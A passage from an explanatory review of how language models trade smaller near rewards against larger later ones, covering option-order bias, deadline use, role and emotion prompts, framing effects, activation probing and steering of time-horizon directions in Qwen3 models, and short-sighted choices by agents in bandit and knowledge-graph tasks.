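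Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred to wait in either order, and their choices also depended on the amounts. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option 62.5 per cent of the time when it paid $100,000 and every time when it paid more. For $20,000 to become $100,000 in the nine and a half years between the payments, it would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year, and to become $300,000, by about 33 per cent. An agent with the 119 per cent discount rate that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4 would have taken the $20,000 every time.

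Order bias also varies too much between models and questions to correct for with a single measurement. Sonnet favoured the second option, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, favoured the first, and only on some questions. Its answers were the same in both orders 92 per cent of the time without a deadline, but never with a two-year deadline.

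How developers train a model may affect whether the order of options changes its choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared models' choices between gambles and found that order affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of this difference.

These effects don't resemble temptation. A model that favours the second option will take whichever reward comes second, near or distant, and would presumably do the same if both rewards were due on the same day.

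### Deadlines

Only the six-month option meets a deadline of one, two or five years, however patient the decision-maker is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define a model's coherence as the share of these questions on which the model chose that option.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 per cent, and the other leading commercial models matched it or came close. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 50 per cent, and an older version, Qwen3-4B, scored 24 per cent. Sonnet's score shows that a model can use a deadline correctly and still have almost no stable preference when no deadline is given.

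Low coherence here reflects a failure of planning that leads to waiting too long, rather than short-sightedness. With two years left before the deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment 82 per cent of the time. The deadline was in its context, but the model failed to use it. A model that always chose the earliest money would have scored 100 per cent for coherence.

A high score is harder to interpret. The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year option when the deadline was under ten years, and almost always did when it was exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models apply a crude rule, "under 10 years means short-term", without working out which investment will pay in time. But the later payment always came at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same cut-off. Moving that payment to seven years would help show which explanation is right, because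 only a model reasoning about the dates would move its cut-off too.

The paper's other evidence is that the smaller Claude models chose by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years. Both investments pay out well before then, so these deadlines rule out neither option. That is much the same as having no deadline, and the models chose by position in that case too. This suggests that they lack a stable preference, and doesn't show that they misunderstand deadlines.

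The framings shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. Most models were more coherent when the prompt mentioned a committee or stressed trade-offs than when it presented a personal choice or added no framing. The prompt already included the deadline, so the committee and trade-off framings may have helped the models use it.

### Instructions to be patient

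An assistant that works for many people should be able to adopt each user's attitude to time. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how well 12 models could do this. They gave each model a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first choice to 13 cents in the eighth, and the model replied with the number of the first choice in which it would wait for the later payment.

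Its reply implies a discount factor for the three weeks between the payments. A model that starts to wait at the second choice, where the earlier payment is 19 cents, has a factor of about 19/20, or 0.95. Mazyaki and colleagues define a model's Manipulability of Time Orientation as

average discount factor when told to be future-oriented − average discount factor when told to be present-oriented.

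The highest possible score is 0.33, for a model whose factor is 0.95 under the first instruction and 0.62 under the second. A score of zero means the instructions made no difference, and a negative score means the model became less patient when told to think of the future.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini came near the maximum. Both write out reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-Chat and Grok-3, related models from the same companies, did not come close. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, possibly because of the answer format. A patient chooser has to give a low number, so a model that loosely associated the future with higher numbers would give a high one instead.

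A model can score low because its answers never change or because they vary erratically. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave widely scattered answers to the same question, and Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random number generators. Neither kind of model will reliably adopt a user's time horizon, but only the first has anything like a fixed preference.

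A high score mainly shows that a model follows instructions. A model that makes present-oriented choices when asked to has not failed. As in Goli and Singh's study, the earlier payment was never immediate, so the answers can't reveal present bias.

Mazyaki and colleagues also varied the role each model was asked to play. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini became more patient as a finance minister and less patient as a person living through a national disaster. Setting the role in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference to any model's choices. The researchers liken the disaster result to present bias in people under stress. But the disaster prompt also included scarce resources and an uncertain future, which are good reasons to want money early. To test whether stress alone had an effect, they would have needed to guarantee both payments and say that the person had no urgent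 need for cash.

### Roles and written reasons

A role can supply reasons for either choice, and two models may pick different reasons. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, the Kirby questions in two roles. One was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other was a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was now in outpatient treatment, like the patients in Kirby's study.

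When the models answered in one word, the heroin role made both less patient. The discount rate k rose by about 60 per cent in each, from 0.0025 to 0.0041 a day in the 4B model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in the 8B model. The change was in the same direction as in Kirby's patients, but even in the heroin role the models were much more patient than the human controls.

The researchers then searched for each model's switching point on each of the 27 questions. They kept the immediate amount and the delay fixed and raised or lowered the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate amount, until the model changed its answer. The table shows the number of questions on which they found a switching point.

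| Model and role | One-word answer | Short reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, employed adult | 26 | 10 |
| 4B, heroin patient | 24 | 3 |
| 8B, employed adult | 8 | 12 |
| 8B, heroin patient | 9 | 13 |

Writing out its reasoning made the 4B model keep choosing the immediate payment. In the role of a heroin patient, it preferred $20 today to $400 in a week, which implies a discount rate (k) above 2.7 a day, more than ten times the top of the Kirby scale. In the role of an employed adult, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it had given possible inflation as one reason not to wait, though inflation is irrelevant over seven days.

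The mean discount rate, k, covers only the questions with a switching point, so it leaves out every question on which the model refused to wait for any reward offered. This can make a model look more patient than it is. In the employed role, for example, the 4B model's mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 when it reasoned first.

The 8B model did the opposite in the heroin role. After reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often because waiting might help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, calling this good for impulse control. But on another question, it chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days and mentioned buying drugs.

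Some of the 8B model's missing switching points can't be signs of extreme present bias, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret missing points that way. In the employed role, the model's k of 0.0016 means it chose to wait on about two-thirds of the original questions, yet the search found switching points for only 8 of the 27. On many of the other 19, the model must have preferred to wait even when waiting earned little or nothing.

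The heroin role may have led the two models to play different patients, rather than making one impulsive and the other self-controlled. The prompt described both a long addiction and a treatment programme with counselling, so it fit either a person in crisis or a person in recovery. The models' stated reasons are poor evidence of how they chose. On one question, the 4B model argued for taking $47 today and answered "now" when the later sum was $924. At $925 it gave almost the same argument but answered "later". The researchers had the models always pick the most likely next token, so each result comes from a single run and might change with small differences in wording.

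### Induced sadness

Sadness makes people less willing to wait for money, an effect that psychologists call "myopic misery". Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to reproduce it in several open models. They first needed to know how the models traded money against time in a neutral state, so they varied the delay between two payments and the premium, which is the extra amount as a share of the earlier payment. For $60 now or $100 in 10 days, the premium is 67 per cent. They then estimated

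P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the delay between the payments, r is the premium and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is indifferent where the sum in brackets is zero. For a normal chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a higher premium.

Qwen3-4B did the opposite, even with its reasoning mode on. It required less extra money for longer delays, which is like requiring 30 per cent more to wait one month but only 10 per cent more to wait three. Most of the other models also lacked the normal pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer delays with or without reasoning. No discount function that falls with delay can describe choices like Qwen3-4B's, so asking how steeply it discounts makes little sense.

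Reasoning had made the models more consistent in tests of general rationality, such as whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but this improvement apparently did not extend to choices over time. The analysis also can't reveal present bias, because its formula uses only the gap between the two payments. Some questions moved both payments later, such as from today and two weeks to two weeks and four weeks, but the formula treats these pairs as the same.

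Tak and colleagues induced sadness either by asking the model to adopt the emotion, using a persona or a short story, or by adding a direction associated with sadness to the model's internal activations. Neither method reliably produced the normal pattern, in which a model waits more often when it earns more per day of waiting. Without that pattern, a change in how often a model waits is weak evidence of myopic misery.

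Tak and colleagues' results for fear in gambles are easier to interpret. After a prompt to feel fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the payoff. In their example, the model works out that the gamble is worth more, then writes that it is declining because the user wants it to show fear, so it is role-playing. Changing the model's activations instead had a smaller effect and left it sensitive to the payoff, which is closer to how frightened people behave. This method is also closer to Loewenstein's idea of a visceral factor, since the prompt doesn't ask for any emotion, though neither fear nor sadness is a craving for the reward on offer.

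### Different descriptions of the same money

Role and emotion aside, the way a question presents the money can affect the answer. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint, reports that models show three effects already familiar from people:

- The magnitude effect: larger sums make people more patient. Someone who takes $10 today over $15 in a month may still choose to wait for $1,500 instead of taking $1,000 today.
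- The sign effect: people discount future losses less steeply than future gains.
- The hidden-zero effect: people are more patient when the question spells out what they will *not* get, as in "$5 today and $0 in two weeks".

The first two arise when the payoffs themselves change, so they are not purely effects of wording. But wording does contribute to the magnitude effect in people. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* found that the effect shrank when the question emphasized the relative difference between the payments. Someone who thinks "50 per cent more" has less reason to treat $15 and $1,500 differently.

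Other explanations of the magnitude effect in people involve self-control. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, a brain-stimulation study, links it to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. A language model has no such region, so the preprint proposes an explanation based on language. It reports that in models' embeddings, large sums lay closer than small ones to words about delay and the future. On this account, "$1,000" makes a model more patient because of the words that tend to appear with that sum.

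That is plausible, since large sums often come up in discussions of pensions and mortgages. But closeness between embeddings doesn't show that the embeddings cause the choices. Writing $60 as 6,000 cents would be a better test, because it makes the number larger without changing the payoff. If the association with large numbers drives the effect, models should become more patient when amounts are given in cents.

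The preprint also argues that the models were not just repeating published findings because, unlike people, they discounted exponentially and showed no decimal effect. The decimal effect is people's greater patience with amounts such as $11.72 than with amounts such as $11.00, which Fassbender and colleagues found in experiments described in the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*. The argument is only moderately strong. Far more has been written about the magnitude effect than about the decimal effect, so a model could have learned only the first from its training text. Exponential discounting also conflicts with the hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

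The hidden-zero effect is the closest of the three to salience, because the extra words add no information. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", they prefer the £120. If the second becomes "£0 today and £120 in 25 weeks", they remain indifferent. According to the paper, the zero added to the first option draws some of the person's attention to the later date, which leaves less weight on the £100. The second option already made them think about the whole 25 weeks, so adding a zero to it has no effect.

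If models also respond only to the first zero, the attentional explanation is more plausible for them. If a model instead becomes more patient whenever the prompt contains extra words about the future, it is more likely to be responding to the words themselves.

### Salience proper

The explicit zero draws attention to getting no money later and makes the chooser more patient. When people are tempted, the near reward attracts their attention and they become less patient. The two effects could have the same cause, but an experiment on one doesn't establish the other.

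Research on choices that don't involve time shows that wording alone can have large effects. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described risky choices by what would be saved or what would be lost. Six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. This difference concerns how the models treat gains and losses, not how vivid either option is.

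*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) comes closer to testing salience, because it examines how agents respond when some information is highlighted. The models often responded differently from people, so findings about human attention may not apply to them. However, the agents were not choosing between sooner and later rewards.

The table groups the changes by the kind of effect they most likely have and gives a way to keep each one out of a test of vividness.

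| Change to the prompt | Likely kind of effect | How to keep it out of a vividness test |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the options | Position | Use both orders equally often |
| "Be present-oriented" | Instruction-following | Give no instruction about time |
| Finance minister, heroin patient, sad persona | Role-play | Use the same role throughout |
| National disaster | Role-play and new information | Guarantee both payments and rule out urgent needs |
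| Explicit zero | Salience of the later date | State the zeros in every version, or in none |

These experiments give strong evidence that context changes models' choices, but not that a near reward tempts them, because none of them changed only how vividly the prompt described the near reward. Testing for temptation would require an experiment like the one designed earlier for the billing agent, with plain and vivid descriptions of the same reward at a near and a distant date.

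## What inside a model carries its time horizon

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can study how the model reaches a choice, which its answers alone don't show. They can record the numbers the network computes between the question and the answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes too. Researchers have begun to do this for a model's time horizon, which is how much of the future it takes into account when evaluating an outcome.

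### Probing, patching and steering

A language model such as Qwen3 processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at the current token. The numbers at any of these points are called activations.

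A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 plans, half for this week and half for the next decade, and record the residual stream activations at layer 20. If a probe can sort new plans by horizon using a weighted sum of these activations, layer 20 contains information about the horizon, but the model may not use this information. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues could predict human choices from Llama 3's embeddings, although the model itself chose differently.

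Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's choice. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, then copy one activation from the first run into the second. Suppose the model favours a six-month investment by 4 points when the prompt gives an eight-month deadline, and a ten-year investment by 4 points when the same prompt has no deadline. If inserting an activation from the deadline run cuts the preference for the ten-year investment from 4 points to 2, the patch has closed a quarter of the 8-point gap. This fraction is called recovery. Disruption is the fraction of the gap closed by patching in the opposite direction, from the run without a deadline into the deadline run, which started with the right answer.

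Activation steering adds the same direction to a model's activations on any prompt. If h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the direction and α is the strength, the model continues its computation from h + αv. A negative α steers the opposite way. If the answers change predictably, then steering along v affects behaviour. The model may still not rely on v in ordinary use, because strong steering could change its answers through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

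### Where a small model represents the horizon

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied all three methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. They chose it partly because it answers without writing out its reasoning first, which makes the tokens of two runs easier to line up.

For the probes, the model's input was a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term answer, with no words for time in either. For example, the short-term answer might have an organization focus on troubleshooting, and the long-term answer on building its culture. Probes distinguished the two kinds of answer about 80 per cent of the time at the first layer, more than 95 per cent from about layer 17, and 99.2 per cent at layer 26 (one mistake in 120 held-out answers). Probes trained on scrambled labels did no better than chance. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95 per cent on answers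 that mentioned dates.

The high score at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, suggests that individual words largely reveal whether an answer is short-term or long-term. The answers came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the probe shows that the Qwen3 model distinguishes short-term from long-term text, but not which it prefers. In a separate test, probes at layers 19 to 31 detected with up to 95 per cent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained a mistake, though this information barely affected the model's confidence in its output. These layers evidently hold much information about things other than time, and the model does not act on all of it.

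The patching experiments used 71 pairs of investment questions. Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect, with a disruption of about 0.56, followed by attention at layer 21 and the MLPs at layers 31 and 35. Disruption at the two attention layers was much higher than recovery, so the model's choice depends on both layers, but neither can restore it alone. When the researchers patched the whole residual stream just before the choice, recovery was low up to about layer 20 and nearly complete by layer 24.

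Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that layers 17 to 35 carry the model's temporal preference. This range is more than half the network, so the methods' agreement on it is weak evidence of a specific mechanism. Their agreement on layer 24 is stronger evidence, because every method except probing picked out its attention step. One of these methods, a faster one that estimates each component's effect from gradients, also scored individual attention heads and MLP neurons. None accounted for more than about 1 per cent of the total, so the computation inside these layers seems to be widely spread.

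It is also unclear whether layer 24 is specific to time. Its attention step ranked first again when the model had to say whether cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef was a short-term or long-term goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks may share a representation of time or only a mechanism for giving one of two answers. All their patching experiments concerned time. Patching an unrelated question, such as whether a fruit is red or yellow, would help distinguish these possibilities.

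Most of the patching evidence concerns how the model handles a stated deadline rather than the model's own patience. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a deadline, and the choice depended on attention as well as the MLPs. In the ten pairs without any deadline, the effect came mainly from attention at layers 21 and 22, and the MLPs hardly mattered. Ten pairs are too few to describe the model's default preference with much confidence. Although the model represents deadlines internally, about half the time it chose an investment that would miss the deadline.

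The pattern may also be less concentrated in larger models. The researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In all of them, attention mattered most 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the network. The peak recovery from patching attention was about 0.9 in the smallest models but 0.2 to 0.3 in those with 4 billion weights or more. The figures for the smallest models may be unreliable, because some of them hardly distinguished the two prompts.

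### From a graded horizon to a two-way choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 4,588 prompts, with deadlines from one second to five centuries, to see how it arranges different horizons. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

A user's message to this model ends with four fixed tokens: a marker that closes the message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, and the word "assistant". At the first marker, the points lie roughly in order from short deadlines to long ones, and prompts that lead to the earlier investment are still mixed with those that lead to the later one. By the word "assistant", the points have split into two groups, one for each choice, before the model has written anything. The attention output changes shape across these tokens, and the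 researchers conclude that attention converts the graded horizon into a two-way choice there, mainly in layers 18 to 24.

The plots show only two of 2,560 dimensions, and the researchers did not test statistically whether the groups differ. Just after the word "assistant", the two groups are also already separate at the first layer, which fits the account poorly. That layer can draw only on the raw words of the prompt, so it can't contain a decision that the model worked out in layers 18 to 24. The early separation more likely reflects wording that predicts the choice, such as the deadline itself.

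### The best layer to read and the best to steer

To steer the model, the researchers took the direction that the probe had found at layer 26 and added it at different layers. They then measured the odds the model assigned to a long-term completion over a short-term one. Without steering, these odds averaged about 1.2 to 1. Steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised them about 3.4-fold, to about 4 to 1.

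Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, before the probe reached its highest accuracy at layer 26. With a strength of 20, steering multiplied the odds by 1.7 at layer 21 but by only 1.3 at layer 26. This agrees with the patching results, in which the choice was largely settled by layer 24. Steering has less chance to change a choice once it is settled, even though a probe can read it very accurately. Another possible reason is that activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so steering of a fixed strength makes a smaller relative change in later layers.

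Steering also changed longer replies. When asked how a team should handle a major organizational challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when steered towards the short term. On a scale from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the long-term reply 6, the short-term reply −3 and the unsteered reply 2. Its instructions included looking for time-related keywords, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings, so the scores may reflect changes in vocabulary as much as changes in priorities. The output became incoherent at a steering strength of 60.

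### Steering patience over money

A stronger test is whether such a direction changes the model's choices between sums of money paid on different dates. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) reports this test on Qwen3-32B, a model with 64 layers and 32 billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off. Shenk also worked on the study of the 4B model, so the two studies are not fully independent.

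They built the direction from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One question, about planning a project, offered "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". At each layer, they subtracted the average activation over the short-term answers from the average over the long-term answers. Used as a probe, the direction correctly sorted 96 per cent of new answers that mentioned time and 77 per cent of those that didn't.

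Steering with this direction strongly affected the model's answers to new questions of the same kind. At layer 44, the model chose the long-term answer 34 per cent of the time at strength −128, 77 per cent with no steering and 93 per cent at strength 128. As a control, Mráz and Shenk steered with equal strength along random directions at right angles to theirs. The largest change was under 6 percentage points, so steering strength alone does not explain the result.

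The money question read like a request for advice, asking which of two offers the user should take, one sum now or another later. The delay ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum from 1 to 100 times the immediate one. For each delay, the researchers estimated an indifference multiplier, the number of times larger the later sum must be before the model is equally willing to recommend either. They calculated it as

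multiplier = 100^s,

where s is the share of the range from 1 to 100, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. If it takes the money now over half of that scale, the multiplier is 10. The table gives the average over all delays when they steered at layer 40.

| Strength | Indifference multiplier | Later sum that matches $100 now | Share choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|---|
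| −128, towards the short term | 8.34 | $834 | 36% |
| 0 | 2.67 | $267 | 55% |
| 128, towards the long term | 1.12 | $112 | 80% |

The effect was greatest over long delays. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always took the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. When steered towards the long term, it was willing to wait for less than 1.8 times the immediate sum. If we assume hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate k is at least 0.027 a day under short-term steering and about 0.0002 a day under long-term steering.

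Across the seven layers tested, the multiplier was 4.6 to 14.5 times as large under negative steering as under positive steering. The random directions also moved the multiplier, in one case by a factor of about 2.6, but not consistently the expected way. This is good evidence that the steering direction affects how the model trades money against delay, because it was built without using any choices between dated payments.

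In the 32B model, the direction was most accurate as a probe at layer 24 on answers that mentioned time, but steering changed choices most at layer 44. This differs from the order of layers found in the 4B model. Mráz and Shenk do not claim that any single layer is best, since steering worked at all seven. Both studies suggest that the best layer for reading a horizon may not be the best for changing it, but they do not suggest that the best layer for steering must be the earlier one.

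### What else the directions may carry

Long-term and short-term answers differ in more than time horizon. One of Mráz and Shenk's questions is what comes first when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage before it spreads, and the long-term answer is to redesign the system so that it doesn't fail again. The short-term answer is also more urgent and concrete, while the long-term one is more abstract and preventive. Subtracting the averages keeps all of these differences. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about distant events, so a direction that represented only abstraction might still make a model look patient.

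The strongest pushes were also so large that they could change much besides time preference. In the experiment with short-term and long-term answers, a push of strength 128 was 36 to 63 per cent of the usual length of the residual stream vector, depending on the layer. Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think about the long term, so it is unclear whether steering offers more control than a prompt.

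They also tested whether steering improved planning on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that requires complete itineraries within a budget. On 180 trips, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did the strongest steering towards the long term. The researchers chose this measure because other scores were already close to their maximum or minimum, and they don't know which checks changed. Planning a trip also doesn't involve choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The improvement could come from a more orderly style of answer, in which case it would be evidence about planning failure more than about impatience.

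Attitudes to risk may be part of the same internal pattern as time preferences. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction for attitudes to risk in several models, using prompts that drew out cautious or bold choices. Steering towards risk seeking lowered the models' implied discount rate, and steering towards risk aversion raised it. Steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money with another person, so it did not change every economic choice equally.

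In people, risk aversion tends to go with patience, but in these models it goes with impatience. Sozou's account of discounting suggests one possible explanation. If a model treats a delayed payment as one that may never arrive, making it more cautious will make it less willing to wait, without changing how it values time itself. Guaranteeing both payments in the prompt would test this. If risk steering then no longer affected patience, the shared direction would concern uncertainty about payment. Mráz and Shenk did not offer their steered model any gambles, so their direction might also carry some attitude to risk.

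### Why this does not yet explain preference reversals

Steering can make Qwen3-32B demand more or less money for waiting, and so look more or less patient. This does not show a preference reversal, in which the choice between two rewards switches as they draw nearer. Steering could also make an exponential discounter more or less patient by changing its discount factor, δ, yet such an agent never reverses. Neither Qwen3 study tested for reversals. Mráz and Shenk's questions always offered the smaller sum immediately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied deadlines and delays, but their patching experiments did not follow the same two rewards as they drew nearer.

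Even if steering stopped a model from reversing its choice on one pair of rewards, the cause might remain. The hyperbolic agent with k at 0.1 a day plans to wait for $100, then takes $60 ten days before the $100 is due. If we lower k to 0.05, it values the $100 at $67 when the $60 comes due, so it waits. But it still discounts hyperbolically. If the smaller reward were $75, it would plan to wait when both rewards were 30 days further away, then take the $75 when it came due.

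To look for a mechanism, researchers would first need a model that reliably reverses its preference when only the date changes. They could then record its activations on an early date, when it prefers the larger reward, and insert them one component at a time into a run on the later date. If a component is involved in the reversal, inserting its early-date activations should restore the choice to wait. They would also need to insert activations from a third prompt, in which the smaller reward is immediate but the model waits because the larger one is worth much more. If these activations restored the choice to wait equally well, the component would probably carry the final choice rather than the nearness of the reward.

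The model should also be closer to a working agent. Both Qwen3 models answered single questions without writing out their reasoning, and reasoning can change a model's patience considerably. The billing agent's context would include a long log, a plan from day one and perhaps a red dashboard. Since the steering directions may encode urgency, researchers could check whether the vivid description of the patch moves the agent's activations towards the short-term end on day 20 but not on day 1. If cancelling that shift made the agent choose the rebuild again, that would be evidence of a salience-driven reversal inside the model.

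## Whether acting agents give up later gains for near ones

A working agent sees a page, a map or a log, takes an action and sees what comes next, without being told the amount and date of each reward it could choose. If it takes a quick gain, a researcher can infer how it values time only after establishing that a larger gain was available later, that taking the quick one ruled it out, and that the agent had worked this out. Most of the short-sighted behaviour that researchers have reported in acting agents fails at least one of these tests, and looks more like a planning failure, a missing record or a goal that differs from the designer's.

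### Settling for a familiar option

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is one of the simplest tasks in which an agent must give something up now to gain later. The agent faces a row of buttons, each of which pays random amounts around its own fixed average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. Trying a new button usually means earning a little less on that press, because the button may be worse than the best one so far, but it may also reveal a better button for all the remaining presses.

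Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this task to three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. They measured greediness by action coverage, the share of the buttons an agent presses at least once. With ten buttons, the model with 2 billion weights covered 40 per cent, and the models with 9 and 27 billion covered 65 per cent. Coverage stopped rising after about ten of the fifty presses. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, all three covered only about 25 per cent.

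The 2B model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even one that earned little reward. Given histories full of repeats, it chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the 27B model. This copying might look like short-sightedness to an observer who saw only the button presses.

To find out whether the 27B model understood the task, the researchers had it write out a standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, and then follow it. UCB scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the agent has rarely pressed. In a common version, the score is

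average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them went to this button. Suppose that after 10 presses, red has averaged 0.5 over 8 presses and blue has averaged 0.3 over 2. Red scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, so the agent should press blue. A button that it has never pressed has an unlimited bonus and goes before both.

The model correctly worked out which button to press 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64). Researchers call this failure to act on a correct answer the knowing-doing gap.

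Steep discounting is a poor explanation for the agent staying on a familiar button here, although it had that effect in Tannira and Bettencourt's choice between a safe option and a risky one. The version of UCB the model calculated gives later presses their full weight, and the model then didn't follow its own answer. Doubling the limit on written reasoning during training, to 512 tokens, also helped the 2B model do about as well as the trained 9B model.

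Another of their results is that the 27B model nearly matched UCB when the agents had to press every button once at the start. They conclude that the model can use information well but doesn't look for it. But an impatient agent would also do well once forced to explore, so this result fits steep discounting too. It would help separate the two explanations to tell the agent that the first press of an untried button will be disappointing, and exactly what reward will follow.

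Reinforcement learning made the models less greedy. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model on its own written reasoning, using the rewards from the buttons as the training signal. Its coverage fell at first, then rose by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. Giving the model an extra point each time it tried a new button raised coverage further, from 50 to 70 per cent. That bonus immediately rewards an action whose benefit comes later, so this further gain doesn't show that the agent had learned to look further ahead.

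Researchers have also tested language models on slot-machine games, but these reveal more about risk than about delay. One such experiment covered 19,200 games and included prompts that stressed goals or rewards. Suppose a spin costs $10 and pays $30 three times in ten, so that the player loses $1 on average. The result of each spin is immediate, and a player may keep going because they like risk, misjudge the odds or have a target they can reach only by winning. None of these reasons requires them to value next year's money any less.

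### Traps at the first step

A bad first move can also attract an agent even when it brings no immediate reward. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by named relations. Each graph contained a route to the answer. The researchers added "myopic traps", moves that score best at the first step but lead away from that route.

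For example, an agent might be asked which country a film's director was born in. It starts at the film, and a scoring rule rates how promising each move looks.

| First move | Score now | Best score one move later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of production | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Filming location | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Director | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

An agent that picks the highest immediate score chooses the country of production, probably because the question mentions a country, and gets stuck. Beam search, which keeps several partial routes, doesn't necessarily help. If it can keep only two, it keeps the first two rows and drops the director before reaching the 0.9 score. An agent that looks one move further ahead chooses the director.

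Wang and colleagues compared these strategies with their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates possible futures three moves deep, uses the outcomes to revise its estimate of how good the first move is, and makes only one move before planning again. The accuracy figures are averages over several models on one set of complex questions.

| Strategy | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy |
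|---|---|---|---|
| Best score now | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search took more traps than the simplest strategy but was still more accurate, possibly because it could keep a trap and the right route at the same time. All the strategies did about equally well when forced to start with the right move, and all of them failed when forced to start with the trap. This is good evidence that the first move caused most of the failures.

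They also prove that the loss from choosing by immediate scores has no upper limit. For any scoring rule that ranks one action above another, someone can design an environment in which following the rule earns nothing and the best route earns as much as you like. In some of these environments, looking one step ahead is enough to avoid the loss. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often real tasks have this structure.

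These are planning failures, because the agent earns nothing for entering the trap and so has no smaller, earlier reward to prefer. Better foresight removes much of the problem, as it does for the noisy forecasters described earlier. But the experimental design is partly responsible for the failure, because the simplest strategy is defined as choosing the option with the highest immediate score.

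Wang and colleagues treat ordinary written reasoning as equivalent to that strategy. This seems too strong, since a model can write out several moves before it makes one. Their results on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, also count against it. An agent trained through reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the best FLARE agent and 61.3 per cent for an agent that relied on prompting alone. Training seems able to provide much of the foresight that FLARE gets from explicit search.

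### Acting against available information

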